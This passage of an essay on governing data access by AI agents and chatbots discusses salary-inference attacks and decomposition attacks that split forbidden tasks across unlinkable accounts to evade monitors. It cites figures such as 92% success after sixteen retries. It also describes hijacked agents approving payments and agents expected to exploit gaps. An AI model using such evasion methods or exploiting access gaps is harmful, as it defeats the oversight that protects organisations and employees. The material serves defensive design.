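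The scoring would also need to change, because refusing one request counts as success in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' test, but a contractor who is refused one answer out of 4,600 still has nearly everything. A more useful score would measure how much of the collection had been extracted before the first flag, or whether the flag came before the answer that revealed a salary. The test should also include people who pool answers from separate accounts, since a monitor that checks each account separately may miss them.

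## What must an organisation know before it can govern the whole sequence?

Ledgers and monitors depend on facts that the requests don't contain. The twelve-employee company's database can record that someone asked for the whole payroll and that someone later asked for the total without Legal, but it needs information from elsewhere to decide whether to answer the second request.

| What the company has to know | What goes wrong if it doesn't |
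|---|---|
| Which requests belong together | An analyst with two accounts gets one total through each |
| On whose behalf an agent acts | Requests from the analyst and the finance manager look like one person's |
| What the task is for | A payroll run looks the same as copying the staff table |
| What the system has already released | The second total looks as harmless as the first |
| Which combinations are restricted | The system knows it is giving out both totals but has no rule against it |

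The first two rows concern linkage, or knowing that two requests come from, or serve, the same party. Linkage is the hardest of these facts to establish, because people can share answers where the company can't see.

### The linkage limit

Suppose the analyst asks for the company total on Monday, and the finance manager asks for the total without Legal on Tuesday. They might never discuss the figures, or they might compare them over lunch and work out Lindqvist's salary. The database log records the same accounts, questions and times in both cases, so a program that decides from the log alone must make the same decision in both. Either it refuses a manager who has done nothing wrong, or it lets the two of them learn the salary.

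*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The paper studies AI services whose harmless answers can be combined to complete a forbidden task, but its argument depends only on who combines the answers, so it also applies to salary totals. In the paper's terms, a linkable group is a set of requests that the service can tell belong together, and an access coalition is the party that pools the answers. One coalition's requests may be spread over many linkable groups, and several coalitions may use the same shared account.

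An organisation cannot find out whether people are pooling answers by analysing the same requests more closely. A suspicion score, a summary or even a draft of the answer is calculated from what the service already has, so it comes out the same either way.

A monitor can still prevent the combination by refusing honest people too, and Sun and colleagues calculated how many. Suppose a restricted combination needs two answers. For each person who plans to combine them, 20 honest people ask for the first answer and eight ask for the second. If nothing distinguishes these people, the cheapest way to block the combination every time is to refuse everyone who asks for the second answer, including the eight. If the company will refuse only B honest requests on average, the combination succeeds with a probability of at least

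max(0, 1 − B/8)

Refusing an average of four honest requests would therefore stop it half the time. If there are several restricted combinations, the 8 becomes a total, found by taking the least requested answer in each combination and adding up the honest requests for those answers. The formula assumes nobody gets a second try.

An organisation can refuse fewer honest requests if it can recognise honest users. A finance manager who asks for the same total every month from the same account is easy to tell from a newcomer. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, stopping every combination meant refusing 17.5% of comparable honest requests when each honest user came through a new account, but only about 0.8% when requests of each kind kept coming from a familiar source. But when people could try again after a refusal, combinations succeeded 37% of the time after two attempts and 92% after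 sixteen, even with familiar sources. An organisation that relies on familiarity therefore also has to limit repeated attempts.

The researchers also ran tests on 91 forbidden programming tasks, split into 365 parts that each looked harmless, and added 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. The table compares three systems when the service can't link the requests for a forbidden task to one another. All three have exact information about which part each answer supplies.

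| What the system keeps track of | Forbidden tasks completed | Comparable honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| What each recognisable user has received | 100% | 0% |
| What all users together have received | 0% | 22% |
| What each group that pools its answers has received | 0% | 0% |

No real service could build the third system, because it would need information about the conversation over lunch. In the main comparison, no realistic monitor that kept refusals of honest requests within set limits stopped more than 3% of the forbidden tasks. One, adapted from the cross-account monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built, stopped none.

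Sun and colleagues constructed the honest requests to match the forbidden tasks, and public data doesn't show how often real users ask for the same things. If hardly anyone has an honest reason to request one of the pieces, refusing it turns away few honest users.

### What has to be added

Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs reliable identity, a cost for creating new identities, or control over how people use the answers.

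An employer already has most of the first two because it issues one account to each employee, and employees can't open more themselves. The operator of a public chatbot knows less because anyone can open an account. It can ask for payment or an identity document, but this excludes people who have neither and exposes those with good reasons to stay anonymous. Privacy-preserving credentials would reduce that exposure by letting people prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are.

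None of this shows whether two real employees share what they have learned. The company can help control use by letting analysts work with the data only inside a closed system and checking results before they leave, as many statistical agencies already do for researchers. This works well against copying a large table, but anyone can remember 701 and 618. For figures like these, the company has to assume that colleagues talk and treat a total released to one of them as released to all.

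### Carrying the user's identity to the database

Because many data agents share one database account, each query must include the user's identity. When the finance manager signs in and starts a task, the agent receives a short-lived token, a signed digital pass that names both the manager and the agent. The agent attaches it to every query, including those it delegates to other agents. The database checks the token, applies the manager's permissions and records both names.

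The agent needs its own identity. If it logs in as the manager, nobody can later tell which of them ran a query. NIST criticised this practice in August 2026, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report. NIST also warned against giving an agent all of its user's permissions, because an agent can work across many tools and datasets in a short time. The database should therefore release only data that the manager may see and that the current task requires.

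In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US give an example of what can happen without such limits. A purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

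*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plans for a project on these problems. In it, NIST also asked the public how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether the user may see the combined answer. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten design principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, agents should be traceable to whoever launched them, and their access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. As Biometric Update describes them, the principles cover who acts and with what authority, so the question about combined answers remains open.

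### Access that ends with the task

A permission can remain in force after the reason for it has gone. In another of the six agencies' examples, a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that approval after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The agencies recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete, and that extra rights granted for a subtask end when the subtask does. FactGate's approved tasks follow the same principle.

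Purpose-based access control also checks why someone wants the data. The owner labels each type of data with its permitted uses, and the system compares them with the purpose of the request. Lahjouji and Colaco describe large data warehouses that do this with automatically generated views, which are versions of a table that hide some of its data. The company could label salaries for payroll, pay enquiries and budgeting. Someone preparing a seating plan would then get names and departments without salaries.

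Because workers can lie about their purpose, the company should also use evidence that they don't control. The phone system could open Abara's record to the help-desk worker when Abara calls, and close it when the call ends. To copy the staff table, the worker would then need a call from every employee. This is much better than a daily limit because it ties each look-up to a reason. It wouldn't stop a patient worker from writing down each salary as the calls came in over a year.

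The method works less well for open-ended analysis. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. An agent looking for anomalies in sales may unexpectedly need the delivery records halfway through. @IT reports that NIST has pointed to pre-approved "flight plans" as one answer. These plans define the range of permitted actions in advance, so the system can stop an agent that goes outside it.

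A flight plan for the department cost report would still include both totals. To exclude the pair, someone has to write a rule about what the results may reveal together, and Lahjouji and Colaco note that there is no settled way to write a privacy policy for a whole series of steps. For salary totals, the company could name the protected facts and use query auditing to find the combinations of totals that would reveal them, but no equivalent calculation exists for answers in ordinary language.

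### Answers whose detail depends on the user's role

A system can give a less detailed answer instead of refusing a question. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) calls this graduated disclosure. In its example, an analyst who asks about quarterly performance learns the revenue trend, while an executive also learns about profit targets and planned acquisitions.

The model reads all the relevant documents, including those the user isn't allowed to see, and adjusts its answer to the user's role. Srivastav and colleagues trained three models to do this by rewarding answers with the right level of detail and penalising any restricted fact, even if reworded or rounded. They tested the models on invented company records with four roles, from intern to executive, and on clinical records with three. The table shows how often an answer disclosed at least one restricted fact.

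| Model | Company records, instructions only | Company records, trained | Clinical records, instructions only | Clinical records, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 46.5% | 6.3% | 58.1% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6% | 14.8% | 45.2% | 38.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.9% | 16.6% | 52.6% | 27.2% |

Training helped in every case, though only a little for Llama on clinical records. A simpler method, in which the model only decides whether to answer or refuse, leaked in 50% to 63% of cases because it doesn't control the detail once the model starts to answer. The trained models also stayed accurate, so they weren't just avoiding the questions.

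These rates are for single answers. If each answer leaked independently 6.3% of the time, someone who asked eleven questions would have about an even chance of seeing at least one restricted fact. The chance would be higher for interns and other junior staff, because the average includes executives, for whom almost nothing is restricted. Vague answers can also add up. If the chatbot tells one employee that the lawyer earns more than 80 and another that she or he earns less than 85, the two employees can together place the salary between 80 and 85.

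The method also relies on the identity controls to establish the user's role. The tests use a hierarchy in which each role sees everything the one below it sees, but in most companies finance and personnel staff each see things that the other may not. Where the company can separate restricted documents in advance, keeping them from the model is safer than training it not to disclose them. Srivastav and colleagues argue that separation is impractical for millions of documents that mix sensitive and ordinary facts. That is a reasonable objection for emails, but a company can still separate a salary table.

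### Human approval of large releases

The six agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending data out of the network. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

Asking for too many approvals defeats the purpose of human review. If an agent runs 1,000 queries and a manager spends ten seconds on each, reviewing one task takes almost three hours. According to @IT, NIST compared the likely result to the fatigue of people who get so many login prompts that they approve them by reflex. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST listing "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals" among the poor practices that revive old vulnerabilities.

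It makes more sense to let the agent work inside the company's systems and ask for approval once, when a large set of records is about to leave. The reviewer then has one decision to make and can see the whole release. This is a good defence against bulk extraction but not against the analyst's subtraction, which needs only two totals and so never triggers the approval.

### The case against watching everyone

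A company could fill in the missing facts by recording more, but the log could itself attract attackers. The six agencies recommend logging users' prompts and the agent's tool use, memory, reasoning and actions. They also warn that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and access keys in one place, as a complete log does. Lahjouji and Colaco likewise count logging systems among the places where an intruder can read data that never appeared in an answer.

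Users' questions alone can form a sensitive compilation. If a company plans to close its Sales department, its managers may ask a chatbot about redundancy pay, ending an office lease and the notice periods of three salespeople. Anyone who reads the log can work out the plan, even if every document about it is secure.

Employees also ask about personal matters, such as sick pay for a long illness, parental leave, or how to complain about a manager. Some won't ask if they know that the company keeps and analyses every question. Customers of a public chatbot have even more to lose, since they may ask about their health or their marriage.

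Monitoring also burdens people most when their legitimate work resembles extraction. A researcher studying unequal pay would ask for the salary total of all the women in the company, and then of the women outside Legal, to check whether one high salary distorts the average. The analyst used the same two queries as a tracker. Auditors need complete records. Khilar's monitors nearly always raised an alarm when a group of accounts ran a legitimate test. Advance approval would prevent some of these alarms, but an auditor who suspects the management may have to explain the purpose of the search to them.

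### Can monitoring be less intrusive?

An organisation can study patterns of use without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described a system that does this, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few users. A model describes each remaining group and checks the description for private information. Staff can learn, without reading what any one person wrote, that many accounts are producing the same kind of spam.

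Clio's summaries are useful for finding large campaigns, but an analyst who subtracts two totals would never form a group big enough to appear in them. Because the summaries hide who is responsible, they also can't be used to stop that person. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs a version of Clio that links results to accounts, which brings back much of the privacy problem. Clio's protections are practical rules and lack the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy.

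Deleting logs quickly limits what an intruder can steal, but a system that deletes its records after 30 days will give the analyst the second total on day 31. The organisation has to keep the record for as long as the answers stay useful, which for salaries may be until the next pay rise. A sensible compromise is to delete the wording of the questions early and keep only what the ledger needs, which for query auditing is a row of ones and zeros for each released total.

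A single ledger for all staff, like a shared privacy budget, guards against staff pooling what they have each seen, but it leads to more refusals. The company can keep it without recording anyone's name, whereas separate ledgers require tracking what each person has seen. For a few sensitive figures, the single ledger seems better.

A refused user also needs a quick way to appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. In the pay study, that person shouldn't be a manager whose decisions are being examined.

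### Data protection law

Privacy law supports limits on access fairly directly. Srivastav and colleagues cite the GDPR's data minimisation principle and the US HIPAA privacy rules, which require organisations to restrict each role to the kinds of health information needed for its duties.

The GDPR also applies to the monitoring itself, because a log of an employee's questions is personal data. An employer can usually rely on a legitimate interest in security, but it must weigh that interest against the employee's rights, tell staff about the monitoring and delete the data when it no longer needs it. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk, the employer must complete a written impact assessment before it starts. If a program alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a dismissal, the employee generally has a right to contest the decision and have a person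 review it. Refusing a single query would rarely have effects that serious.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's messages and dismissed him for using a work account privately. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the employee because the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked, among other things, whether he had been told in advance how extensive the monitoring would be and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A company would have trouble with the last point if it logged every query to protect a table that half its staff never needed to open, since it could have removed their access instead.

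### Less access or more monitoring?

In their official guidance, the six agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep data agents away from the payroll. The agencies also call for continuous monitoring, including checks that an agent did what it was supposed to do. They suggest limiting how fast an agent may work, but they don't recommend keeping a running record of the data it has released.

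In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for handling incidents with AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these combine minimal access with network connections routed through a monitored gateway. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies expect agents to find and exploit gaps frequently, which is a good reason not to depend on either method alone.

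Reducing access should usually take priority over monitoring when the two compete for money or attention. It doesn't require knowing a person's motives, it stops thefts that monitoring would miss, and it creates no new collection of data to protect. If the company reports Finance and Legal as one figure to everyone who doesn't need them separately, most staff never receive the totals that reveal Lindqvist's salary, and nobody has to monitor their queries.

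Close monitoring is easiest to justify for the few people whose jobs require wide access, such as help desk staff and the pay researcher, who has no other source for the figures. The company can tell them about the monitoring when they take the job.
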